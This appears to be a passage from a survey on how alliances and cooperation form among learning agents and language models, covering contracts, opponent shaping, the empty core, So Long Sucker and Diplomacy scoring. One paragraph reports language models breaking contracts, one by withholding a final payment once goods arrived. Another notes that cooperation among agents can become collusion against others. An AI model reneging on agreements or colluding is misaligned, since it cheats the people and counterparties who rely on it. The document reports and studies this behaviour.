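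One player has to give first, and the other then does better by not reciprocating. Once Ada has given Ben a chip, he gets 1/2 if he gives her one in return and 1 if he discards instead. Spreading the trade over several rounds doesn't help. The player who is due to give the last chip can win alone by discarding it, so her partner won't give the chip before it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier chip, so neither player gives any.

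Independent learners soon stopped giving chips, and their games ended in three-way draws. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a simple program that copied another learner's moves. The copied learner discovered that its gifts were returned, and the pair shared the win. The third agent at first learned to discard, then moved more or less at random because nothing it did affected its reward. Independent learners could therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that reliably returned gifts, but they didn't learn to become such partners themselves.

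### Binding contracts

Hughes and colleagues next let the agents sign contracts. At each time step, an agent can name a partner, the action it wants from that partner and the action it promises in return. If two agents offer each other the same deal, it becomes binding, and the game blocks them from making any other move. If Ada and Ben both propose to exchange chips, for example, neither can take the other's chip and then discard their own instead of giving it. The agents learn what to offer from the game's ordinary reward.

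When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two consistently shared the win and excluded the third. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated. As training went on, the agents discarded fewer chips and signed more contracts. In 50 games after training, players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

Hughes and colleagues compare the movement of chips to economic output, but warn that this is only a toy model. The comparison is also limited because trade in Gifting creates no extra reward. Compared with a three-way draw, each ally gains 1/6 and the outsider loses 1/3.

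### Contracts backed by penalties

In a second version, agents could break their contracts, but an agent that didn't carry out its promise within six time steps received a penalty of 1. An agent that betrayed its partner and won the entire reward would then get 1 − 1 = 0, compared with 1/2 for a shared win.

Untrained agents move at random, so they break most of the contracts they sign. They can avoid penalties either by keeping contracts or by never signing any, and they learn not to sign sooner than they learn to keep contracts. Hughes and colleagues therefore forced them to try contracts during training. The program picked a random contract between two free agents and made each agent offer it with a probability of at least 1/2. As the agents got better at keeping contracts, signing became worthwhile.

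At first, the agents signed contracts to discard chips, which they were already doing. Later they signed contracts to exchange chips, and pairs shared the win while the third player got nothing. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they still broke some agreements.

In both versions, the designer supplied an enforcer that detected every breach and used no resources. The contracts also covered only single moves between two players. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents in larger worlds would need contracts that cover broader outcomes, or would need to hand their decisions to a common agent.

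### Paying for cooperation

A contract over actions appeals only to agents who gain from the actions themselves. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, point out that nobody would sign a promise to clean the river in Cleanup, the apple-picking game from the previous section. Their contracts instead transfer reward between agents, so that those who eat apples can reward those who clean.

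A prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can make cooperation the better choice. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay a cooperator 1.5, both get −1.5 when only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does (−1 against −1.5 if the other cooperates, −1.5 against −2 if the other defects). Both players want to sign because they would each get −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

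Christoffersen and colleagues prove that such contracts lead to the highest possible total reward in every equilibrium that holds up at each stage of the game. The result requires that one agent proposes the contract, any agent can veto it, and the agents can see the full state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts. The proposer keeps the entire gain, and the others do no better than without a contract. If several agents can propose contracts, the total reward may be lower than the maximum.

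Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight agents. Ordinary training worked well in simple games but often failed in harder ones. They then had agents practise under randomly drawn contracts before the agents learned which to propose or accept, much like forced signing in Gifting. With this change, total reward in the harder games nearly always matched or exceeded that of a single program controlling all the agents. The researchers still had to design the form of each contract by hand.

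All these games allow everyone to gain. But in a constant-sum game, a contract that needs everyone's consent achieves nothing, because Cleo would veto any deal that helped Ada and Ben at her expense. An alliance therefore needs a contract that binds its members without the outsider's consent.

Payments could still be useful within such an alliance. In Odd One Out, Ada and Ben could agree that she always chooses tails, he always chooses heads, and whichever of them wins alone pays half the winnings to the other. Each gets 1/2 every round, so they no longer have to trust each other to take turns. Neither gains by switching sides, whatever Cleo picks.

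The outcome also depends on who commits to payments and when. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), players make binding commitments over several rounds, with a cap on each round's payments. If anyone departs from the plan, the others stop and play an equilibrium that leaves the deviator worse off. The cap prevents the deviator from using a large payment to escape this punishment. In theory, this leads the players to the outcome with the highest total payoff.

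### Contracts between language models

Language models can both write contracts and choose among them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. Under the contract rule, the models proposed payments, voted on the proposals, and decided whether to accept the winning proposal. The table compares contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

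| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No support | 0.07 |
| New partners, with detailed records of past play | 0.23 |
| New partners, with simpler records | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments | 0.80 |

One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. None of the games had an outsider, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among some agents can amount to collusion against others.

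In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares. Players paid for each square with a chip of its colour, and often needed their partner's chips. Without contracts, the models broke an average of 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's move. When they could turn an agreement into code that made the payments automatically, their joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

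On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68% with a contract, while the other's did not change significantly. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during play, could do harm. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 46% of the time with such a contract, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with one written in code. Wyse and colleagues found that models with a contract in ordinary language proposed fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

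Without enforcement, models often break the contracts they sign. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had three recent models act as customers or suppliers under an 11-week contract. Each model's partner was a program that kept the contract unless the model broke it first. The models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke it most often when acting as a customer, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. Telling the models not to cheat, or reminding them of future dealings, cut the rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models usually earned less.

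### Agents that anticipate each other's learning

Another approach, opponent shaping, changes how agents learn without changing the game. An ordinary learning agent treats the other players as a fixed part of its environment. An agent that uses opponent shaping takes into account that its actions will change what the others learn.

The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in which an agent estimates how its behaviour will affect its opponent's next update. If Ada used LOLA in Matching, she would take into account that choosing tails more often weakens Ben's incentive to choose heads. This would give her a reason to cooperate that an ordinary learner lacks, though it may not outweigh her own incentive to choose heads.

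*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends opponent shaping to language models in repeated games, lists LOLA's weaknesses. The agent must know how its opponent learns, its estimates are noisy, and it looks only one update ahead. M-FOS, a method developed after LOLA, avoids these problems by learning over many games how the agent's behaviour changes the opponent.

Advantage Alignment, a method by Duque and colleagues, can handle more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its central formula. If A_i(t) is the advantage to agent i of the actions at time t, meaning how much better they are for it than its average prospects, the agent learns from

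A_i(t) + βγ × (Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A_i(k)) × Σ_{j≠i} A_j(t).

Here γ discounts rewards over time and β sets the strength of the added term. This term rewards the agent for actions that help the others if things have gone well for it so far, and for actions that hurt them if things have gone badly.

This formula can't create an alliance in a zero-sum game, because the other players' advantages add up to −A_i(t) and the added term only rescales the agent's own advantage. To favour Ben over Cleo, Ada would need to give their advantages different weights.

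*Leading the Pack* (2023) tested shaping with larger groups in games where cooperation can raise the total reward. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers and fell when there were more. In Snowdrift, where only one player has to do the work, having more shapers helped them coordinate on which ordinary learner to exploit. That comes close to an alliance against an outsider, although the game is not constant-sum.

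### Alliances against an outsider without contracts

Few experiments test whether learning agents can ally against another player. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for learning agents, includes an eight-player version of rock, paper, scissors in which alliances are "possible in principle". But its scenarios place one learner among seven ready-made bots, so they don't show whether learners would ally with each other. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) finds a similar gap in language-model research, which mostly concerns two-player games.

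*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) is the main exception, because its agents formed alliances without contracts. In each training game, the program sorted agents into random groups whose members shared some of their reward. Each agent received only an unreliable report of who shared with whom, so it had to judge the others partly by their behaviour. In the test games, every agent kept its own reward.

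One test was Prisoner's Buddy, in which five agents repeatedly choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. Agents trained only on their own reward formed no pairs and averaged 0. Baker's agents formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the game, though an odd number of players always leaves at least one agent out.

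In Oasis, three agents try to stay alive in a simulated world with enough food for two. They can attack one another, and an agent that dies returns after a delay. Two agents therefore benefit from keeping the third away from the food, but each may have an incentive to change sides when its partner is injured. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among agents trained only on their own reward, but with Baker's agents, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game.

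These alliances controlled the food less reliably than agents trained as a fixed team of two. They were also slow to appear, and every 1,000 rounds of training in Oasis took about 3.8 million games. The outsider learned through the same training, so the results don't show how the alliances would fare against an opponent that set out to break them.

*Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) models an outsider who responds deliberately to an alliance. Two players fight a common adversary on separate sets of battlefields, and one can transfer part of its budget to the other. The adversary sees the transfer before dividing its own forces. The transfer leaves the giver with less to spend, so the giver can gain only if the adversary moves enough forces away to face the stronger partner. That gain is harder to achieve when part of the transfer is lost in transit.

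*Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026) analyses a related model in which two players can transfer budgets, battlefields or both. In almost every case, some transfer raises their combined payoff. It may not benefit both players, so the one who gives something up may need a share of the other's winnings.

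## Whether an alliance holds against unequal interests and outside offers

The contracts in the previous section worked because the game prevented or punished breaches. Without such enforcement, an alliance may break up because one member prefers some other action to her part of the common plan, or because an outsider offers her a better deal.

### A plan that each ally is willing to follow

*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, which Youzhi Zhang posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026, addresses unequal interests. It keeps the model of a fixed team against one adversary but lets teammates have different payoffs.

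A co-opetition equilibrium consists of a correlated plan for the team and a strategy for the adversary. Before play, a mediator draws a joint action from the plan and privately tells each teammate her own part of it. Two conditions must hold. The adversary's strategy must be a best reply to the plan, and no teammate who has heard her own instruction may expect to gain by doing something else. If x_T is the team's plan, x_n the adversary's strategy and u_i the payoff of teammate i, the second condition is

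Σ_{a_−i} x_T(a_i, a_−i) × [u_i(a_i, a_−i, x_n) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i, x_n)] ≥ 0

for every teammate i, every instruction a_i and every alternative a_i′. The sum runs over all the instructions that the other teammates might have received.

Zhang's main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers, Ada and Ben, head towards each other and each can dare or give way. Cleo is the adversary, but one of her two actions is always better for her, so she has no real choice. Ada's payoff is listed first.

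| | Ben gives way | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada gives way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ada dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The methods for fixed teams need a single payoff for the whole team. Applying them here would require replacing each pair of payoffs with its average, which is 6 if both give way, 4.5 if one dares and 0 if both dare. In the averaged game, giving way is better whatever the partner does, so the recommended plan is for both to give way, for a total of 12. But in the original game, Ada gets 7 instead of 6 if she dares while Ben gives way, and the same is true for Ben. Each is therefore tempted to dare, and if both do, they get nothing.

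A mediator can do better. Half the time, it tells both Ada and Ben to give way. A quarter of the time, it tells only Ada to dare, and the remaining quarter, it tells only Ben to dare.

If the mediator tells Ada to dare, she knows that Ben will give way, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If it tells her to give way, Ben will also give way with probability 2/3 and dare with probability 1/3. Obeying then gives her an average of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, and daring gives her the same average, 2/3 × 7 = 14/3. Ben is in the same position, so both are willing to follow the plan. Their average total is 1/2 × 12 + 1/2 × 9 = 10.5.

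No plan that both allies would follow has a higher total. If the mediator told both to give way at the same time more often, an ally told to give way would do better by daring. Without a mediator, the allies' total is 9 in an equilibrium where one always dares and the other always gives way, and averages about 9.3 in the equilibrium where each dares one time in three.

The mediator needs no power to punish anyone, but it has to keep each player's instructions private. If Ada knew that Ben had also been told to give way, she would dare. Zhang suggests that the United Nations could be the mediator for countries that share an adversary, such as climate change, but disagree about what to do.

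Averaging Ada's and Ben's payoffs is a mistake only because nobody can make them share. If they could bind themselves to pool their payoffs and split them equally, the averaged table would be correct. They would then both give way and get 12, which is 1.5 more than they get without an enforcer.

A mediator can't safely include the adversary in its plan. In another of Zhang's examples, one teammate plays chicken against the adversary, and the mediator gives them instructions in the same proportions as before. The adversary can ignore the mediator and always dare without lowering her own payoff, which cuts the team's payoff from 5.25 to 1.5.

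### The cost of finding such a plan and of ignoring differences

Finding even one co-opetition equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The best-known problem in the class is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and Zhang shows that any such game can be written as a team game. Suppose Ben has only one action, and his payoff is whatever makes all three players' payoffs sum to zero. Ada and Cleo can then have any payoffs, so solving the team game means solving an arbitrary two-player game. Finding the co-opetition equilibrium with the highest total payoff for the team is NP-hard.

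Both problems become easy in zero-sum games where each ally's incentives are proportional to the team's. For example, Ada might always get 80% of what the team wins and Ben 20%. Anything that raises the team's payoff then raises both of theirs, and linear programming finds the best plan in polynomial time, as it does for one-shot games with identical payoffs. So an unequal split alone doesn't make allies disagree about the plan. In the game of chicken, they disagree because the split depends on what they do. If only one of them dares, that player takes 7/9 of the total.

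Zhang measures the harm from averaging by a "price of ignoring heterogeneity". This is the team's total in the best co-opetition equilibrium, minus what the team gets if it adopts the averaged plan and everyone who can gain by leaving that plan does so at once. In the game of chicken, the price is 10.5 − 0 = 10.5. (Zhang's proof calls it infinite, which would be true of a ratio but not of a difference.)

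Zhang also claims that the price can grow without limit, and offers a family of chicken games as proof. A player who dares alone gets m, and her partner gets m − 5. Each gets m − 1 if both give way, and 0 if both dare. The game above has m = 7. By the same calculation, the best plan that both will follow has both give way with probability (m − 5)/(m − 3), and their total payoff is 2m(m − 4)/(m − 3).

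| m | Best total that both allies will support | Loss if both leave the averaged plan | That loss divided by m | Loss if only one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 1.88 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 197.9 | 197.9 | 1.98 | 2.9 |

The price grows without limit only because the payoffs do. It is always less than twice the largest payoff in the game. Counting the original game's payoffs in cents instead of dollars would have the same effect without changing anyone's choices. If payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, two teammates can never lose more than 2.

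Nearly all of the loss also depends on both allies daring at the same moment. If only one of them leaves the averaged plan, the team ends up less than 3 below the best supportable total, however large m is. The example still shows that, for every value of m, a team can lose everything by averaging.

### Outside offers and the empty core

In the game of chicken, Cleo has no way to tempt Ada or Ben. The three-player majority game is the standard model of an outsider who can tempt an ally. In it, any two players can take a pot worth 1 and divide it however they like. It is the same as the naming game from the first section, but with side deals allowed.

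A group blocks a division of the pot if it could give each of its members more by acting alone. The core is the set of divisions that no group blocks. An exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cooperative Games* is to show that the core is empty in the majority game, where any two of the three players can take the whole pot. Suppose the pot is 1 and Ada, Ben and Cleo get a, b and c. If no pair blocks this division, then a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, which is impossible because a + b + c is only 1.

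Whatever the allies agree on, then, the outsider can make one of them a better offer. The negotiations might go like this:

| Step | Offer | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada and Ben agree to split equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Cleo offers Ben 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Ada offers Cleo 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Ben offers Ada 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | Cleo offers Ben 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

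Both members of each new pair gain by forming it, and the bargaining could go on for ever.

The same trouble arises in every constant-sum game in which players gain anything by allying. Suppose the total is 1 and Cleo can secure some amount alone. Ada and Ben can secure the rest by working together, so they will block any division that gives Cleo more than she could secure alone. By the same argument, no player can safely have more than they could secure alone. But if allying brings any gain, those amounts add up to less than 1, so no division of the whole total is safe. A safe division requires that all the players together can produce something extra. In the majority game, the three players would need to be able to win at least 1.5 as a group, while each pair could still win only 1.

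### Which bargains are likely

Since no single division is safe, von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a stable set of divisions. One division beats another if some pair of players can bring it about and both get more than they would under the other. In a stable set, no division beats another in the set, and every division outside the set is beaten by at least one inside it.

In the majority game, the three equal splits, which give 1/2 each to Ada and Ben, to Ada and Cleo, or to Ben and Cleo, form a stable set. None of them beats another, because one member of the new pair would gain nothing from the switch. In any other division, at least two players have less than 1/2, so both would gain from an equal split between themselves.

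The chain of offers shows why an ally might refuse to leave such a split. Ben accepted 0.6 in step 2, which left Cleo with 0.4. Ada could then win Cleo over by offering her 0.5, and Ben finished with nothing.

However, the majority game has other stable sets. In some, one player receives a fixed amount below 1/2, perhaps by custom, and the other two may divide the rest in any way. The theory does not determine which set will apply or which pair will form. *What is a VNM stable set, really?* (Nisan, 2021) cites a result by Lucas that some games have no stable set.

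Models that specify the steps of bargaining give more precise predictions. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (Moldovanu, 1992), one player proposes a group and a division of what it can win. If a member rejects the proposal, that member makes the next one. If all members accept, the game ends. When the core is empty and no group of players can gain from a lasting joint deviation, only a pair can form, and each member's share does not depend on which pair it is.

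For every pair, these shares must add up to exactly what that pair can win. In the majority game, that gives 1/2 to each partner. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben can win 1 together, Ada and Cleo 0.8, and Ben and Cleo 0.6, while all three together can still win only 1. Then Ada's share is 0.6 with either partner, Ben's is 0.4 and Cleo's is 0.2. Ada gets the most because she is the most useful partner to both of the others.

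Montero and Possajennikov (2022) reach a similar conclusion about players who adjust their demands over time, with occasional random changes. In three-player games, the demands nearly always settle in the core if there is one. If the core is empty, the players settle on a single set of demands.

In Moldovanu's model, a deal is final once everyone in the group has accepted it. The outsider can influence the terms beforehand, because each partner could have turned to her instead, but she can't break up the alliance afterwards. If she could keep making offers, the allies would be back in the endless chain.

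### Rules that fix the shares

An alliance becomes much safer if the rules fix how the winners share. Suppose every winning pair must split the pot equally and can't make side payments. Cleo can then offer Ada only 1/2, which Ada already gets with Ben. All three pairs are now in the core, since no player can gain by switching partners. The full-win rule has the same effect.

Neither rule gives Ada a reason to stay with Ben. She is indifferent between her two possible partners, so a small favour from Cleo outside the game could be enough to make her switch.

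Fixed shares can also give players a reason to prefer one partner over another. Suppose Ada has strength 4, Ben 3 and Cleo 2, and the winning pair must split the pot in proportion to strength. Any two together are stronger than the third.

| Winning pair | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Ada and Cleo | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Ben and Cleo each get their largest possible share by allying with the other, so neither has a reason to leave. Ada would offer either of them more, but the rule forbids it. Her strength leaves her worse off because it entitles her to a large share without making her any more necessary. If the players could bargain freely, their strengths of 4, 3 and 2 would make no difference, since any two of them can win together.

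### Side deals that nobody enforces

An outsider can outbid an ally only if her offer is believable. Nash equilibrium considers only changes that one player makes alone, but two stricter kinds of equilibrium also consider changes that players make together. The two differ in how far they assume players can trust a side deal.

| Equilibrium | Changes it must withstand | Assumption about side deals |
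|---|---|---|
| Nash | A change by any one player | Nobody makes any |
| Strong | A joint change by any group, if every member gains | The group will carry out whatever it agrees |
| Coalition-proof | A joint change by any group, if every member gains and no smaller part of the group would then change again | Players can talk but can't bind themselves |

Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959, and Bernheim and colleagues introduced coalition-proof equilibrium in 1987. Moldovanu gives the definition of the second, which builds up from small groups to large ones. For a single player, a coalition-proof equilibrium is the player's best action. With more players, a set of strategies is self-enforcing if the members of every smaller group are playing a coalition-proof equilibrium among themselves when everyone else's strategies are fixed. A self-enforcing set is a coalition-proof equilibrium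 if no other self-enforcing set is better for every player. Every strong equilibrium is also coalition-proof, but some games have no equilibrium of either kind.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain if they switched to cooperation together. It is still coalition-proof, because either player would then break the deal and defect. The mediator's plan in the game of chicken is similar. Ada and Ben would each average 6 instead of 5.25 if both gave way every time, but neither could rely on the other to do it.

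The distinction also matters for Cleo's offers. Suppose Ada and Ben have named each other, the rules pay each winner 1/2, and Cleo promises Ada an extra 0.1 out of her own winnings if Ada switches. If someone will enforce the promise, Ada and Cleo both gain, so the original alliance is not a strong equilibrium. If nobody will, Cleo has no reason to pay once she has won, so Ada can expect only the 1/2 she already has, and the alliance survives. Paying in advance doesn't help Cleo, because Ada could take the 0.1 and stay with Ben.

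When nobody enforces agreements, allies find it harder to rely on each other, and outsiders find it harder to lure an ally away with promises. An alliance is most at risk when an outsider can offer something that does not have to be delivered later, such as a larger share that the rules award.

When Ben and Cleo plan to desert Ada, the test for coalition-proof equilibrium covers whether Ben or Cleo would break their new deal alone, but not whether Ada could respond by winning Cleo back, as she did in step 3 of the chain of offers. A betrayal may therefore count as a credible threat even when Ben, looking further ahead, would be afraid to take part.

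*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* tests a weaker kind of stability among language models, in which no agent would prefer to switch groups on its own. Six agents, based on 2024 versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, sorted themselves into groups to answer questions. The groups settled in 73.2% of trials when a prompt led each agent through the skills in each group and the effort of coordinating it, and in 41.8% when the agents only stated a preference.

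The groups had no opponents and no prize to fight over, so no outsider tried to break them up. The test also judged stability by asking the models whether they wanted to move. By the paper's formula for a group's value, every agent should have preferred to work alone, because it would earn at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.19 in a pair. Yet the groups averaged about two members. The results therefore measure how consistent the models' stated preferences were, but provide little evidence about whether their alliances would survive better offers.

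### Joining forces against the leader

Outsiders who can't win over an ally with an offer may combine with one another instead. If Ada and Ben have allied in a four-player game, Cleo and Dan have an obvious reason to form a counter-alliance. Players have the same reason to combine against a single player who gets too far ahead.

Players can do this without any agreement. Suppose three people fire at one another at the same time. Ada hits her target 90% of the time, Ben 70% and Cleo 50%, and each aims at the more dangerous of the other two. Ben and Cleo both fire at Ada, so she survives the first round with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Ada fires at Ben, who survives with probability 0.1. Cleo is certain to survive because nobody fires at her. A player who expects the others to target the strongest player has good reason to avoid looking like the leader.

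In 1957, the psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested how people respond to a stronger player. Groups of three played a board game in which each player's moves were multiplied by a fixed weight. Any two players could combine their weights and agree on how to split the prize. When the weights were 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players allied in about two-thirds of the games. When one player was stronger than the other two combined, most games had no alliance.

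With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any two players could win and divide the prize as they liked, so this was a majority game. In theory, all three pairs were equally likely. The players may have expected a stronger partner to demand a larger share, as in the proportional split above. They may also have wanted to stop the apparent leader, or misjudged how much the weights mattered. We can't tell which from the choice of partners alone.

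Opposing a leader is a common effort like those in the section on free-riding, so each outsider would prefer that someone else do it. Suppose Ada is about to take a pot worth 1. Ben and Cleo can each pay 0.2 to stop her, and only one needs to. If either does, all three have an equal chance of winning it.

If Ben expects Cleo to act, he should leave it to her, which gives him 1/3 instead of 1/3 − 0.2 = 0.13. If he expects her to do nothing, he should act himself, because 0.13 is better than 0. In one equilibrium Ben always acts, and in another Cleo always does, but each player prefers the one in which the other acts. In a third equilibrium, each acts with probability p. Acting and waiting must then be equally good, so p/3 = 1/3 − 0.2 and p = 0.4. The probability that both wait and Ada takes the pot is therefore 0.6² = 0.36.

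More outsiders can make the leader safer. With three outsiders who each have as much at stake as Ben and Cleo do here, each acts with a probability of about 0.23, and there is a 46% chance that nobody acts. A counter-alliance has to agree on whose turn it is to bear the burden of acting, and the leader can exploit any delay.

### Choosing the winner

An outsider who can no longer win may still be able to decide who wins. Players call this kingmaking, and the game of nim in the first section is an example.

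A kingmaker who cares only about winning is indifferent between the remaining candidates, so a grudge, a debt or a promise about the next game may decide the choice. Such a player's threats are also unusually believable, because someone who has already lost gives up nothing by carrying them out.

An alliance can be protected by a betrayed player's power to choose the winner. Suppose Ada and Ben are on course to win and split the pot equally. Ada could instead betray Ben and compete with Cleo for the whole pot, but Ben would then choose between the two of them. If he hands the pot to Cleo with probability r, Ada can expect 1 − r of the pot from betraying him, compared with 1/2 from keeping her word. She stays loyal if r is more than 1/2. But if Ben has no such influence once he is beaten, he cannot deter her this way.

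### So Long Sucker

Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed a game in 1950 in which players need allies but only one player can win. *So Long Sucker* (Hausner, Nash and colleagues, 1964), their account of the game, warns that a player has to enter temporary agreements that nobody can enforce, and may at some point do best to break one.

The four players each start with seven chips of their own colour, in view of everyone. The main rules are:

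- *Moving.* A player puts a chip on the table or on top of a pile. She then gives the next move to any player, including herself, whose colour isn't in that pile. If all the players' colours are in it, the move goes to the player whose most recently played chip is furthest down.
- *Capturing.* When two chips of the same colour land on top of each other, the player of that colour removes one chip in the pile from the game, keeps the rest and moves next.
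- *Prisoners.* A player can use captured chips of other colours like her own. She can also destroy them or give them away at any time, but she can't take back a gift.
- *Defeat.* A player who receives the move and has no chips is out, unless someone gives her a prisoner. The move then returns to whoever gave it to her. If that player has no chips either, she is out as well.
- *Winning.* The last survivor wins, even if she has no chips left.
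- *Agreements.* Players can make any agreement openly at the table and break it without penalty. They can't confer in private or make deals before the game.

At the start, players hold only chips of their own colour, so a player who puts one down has to give the move to someone else unless she has made a capture. To capture a pile later, she needs the others to leave her chip on top and let her move again.

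De Carufel and Jerade (2024) describe a typical deal in *So Long Sucker*. Red wants to capture a pile, but it is Yellow's move, and Yellow is short of chips. At Red's suggestion, Yellow plays a blue chip on an empty space and gives the move to Red. Red captures the pile and gives Yellow a yellow chip from it. They consider such a deal the only way to guarantee a capture, but Yellow has to help first, and Red could then keep the chip.

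The rules also give players other than the two partners considerable influence. Anyone who has the move may be able to pass it to a player without chips, whose survival then depends on the players who hold prisoners. A player can use the prisoners she holds to bargain, by threatening to destroy them or offering to return them to their owner. Since gifts are irrevocable, a player can give something in advance in exchange for help, but she can't make the recipient provide that help.

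No alliance can last until the end, because the last two players have nothing left to agree on. De Carufel and Jerade work out winning strategies for this stage when only the survivors' two colours remain. Prisoners, the opponent's chips that a player holds, are especially useful here because a player who puts one on an empty space moves again, whereas if she plays her own chip there, the opponent moves next. A player loses when she has to move and has no chips, so someone who knows these strategies can often see in advance which partner she could beat. She then has a reason to betray her other allies while she still can.

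A version of the game named after Hofstra gives losing players more points the longer they last. The first player to go out scores 1, the next two score 2 and 3, and the winner scores 4. Two allies who stay together until the other players are out are sure of at least 3 points each, whereas under the original rule the ally who comes second gets nothing for her loyalty. If the allies are evenly matched in the final stage, each can expect 3.5 points, compared with an average of 2.5 for all four players.

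## How the scoring of wins and draws changes alliances

The Hofstra version of So Long Sucker encourages loyalty by giving points to some of the losers. In Diplomacy, a larger game, tournaments, websites and AI researchers use the same movement rules but score the results differently, so the effects of scoring can be seen there too.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Seven players each control one of the great powers of early twentieth-century Europe: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet per centre, and can build more units as it gains centres. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins alone.

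In Diplomacy, players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so a unit needs support from a neighbouring unit to drive another out of a province. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes cooperation as almost essential for victory, although only one player can win.

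The survivors can also end the game in a draw on any turn if they all agree. Experienced players often agree to one, because they tend to join forces in time to stop anyone from reaching 18.

The official rules of Diplomacy have never set a number of points for a draw. Luiz Neto traces their history in the magazine Diplomacy World (2020). In a draft from about 1958, the game's inventor, Allan Calhamer, wrote that if nobody won, all the remaining powers would "share the victory equally". The rules published in 1959 said only that the survivors draw, and since 1961 the rules have said that survivors share "equally in a draw". Organisers of leagues and tournaments need points to rank players, so they have invented their own scoring systems. World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* lists about 50.

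### Four ways to score a draw

Under each of the following rules, a player who wins alone gets 1 point. For a draw, let n be the number of surviving players and C_i the number of centres player i holds.

- *Draw-size scoring* gives each survivor 1/n.
- *Sum-of-squares scoring* gives player i a score of C_i²/ΣC_j², where the sum runs over all players.
- *Proportional scoring* gives player i a score of C_i/ΣC_j.
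- *Rank-based scoring* depends only on the order of the players. In a version called Carnage, the player in place r gets (8 − r)/28, so first place is worth 7/28 and last place 1/28. Tied players share the points for their places, and eliminated players keep the points for theirs.

Gray and colleagues call the first two rules the most common. All four divide a single point in a draw, so the game remains constant-sum, but they differ in what an ally can gain and from whom.

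Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are the last three survivors, and Ada and Ben are allies. The table shows Ada's score if the game ends in a draw.

| Centres of Ada, Ben and Cleo | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares | Proportional | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 2 | 0.333 | 0.496 | 0.471 | 0.232 |
| 17, 17, 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.232 |
| 12, 12, 10 | 0.333 | 0.371 | 0.353 | 0.232 |
| 14, 10, 10 | 0.333 | 0.495 | 0.412 | 0.250 |

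### Eliminating a small survivor

At 16, 16 and 2, Cleo gets a third of the points under draw-size scoring if she survives, so eliminating her raises each ally's score from 0.333 to 0.5. Under sum-of-squares scoring, she gets less than 0.008, and eliminating her raises each ally's score only from 0.496 to 0.5. Under the rank-based rule, the allies gain nothing by eliminating her.

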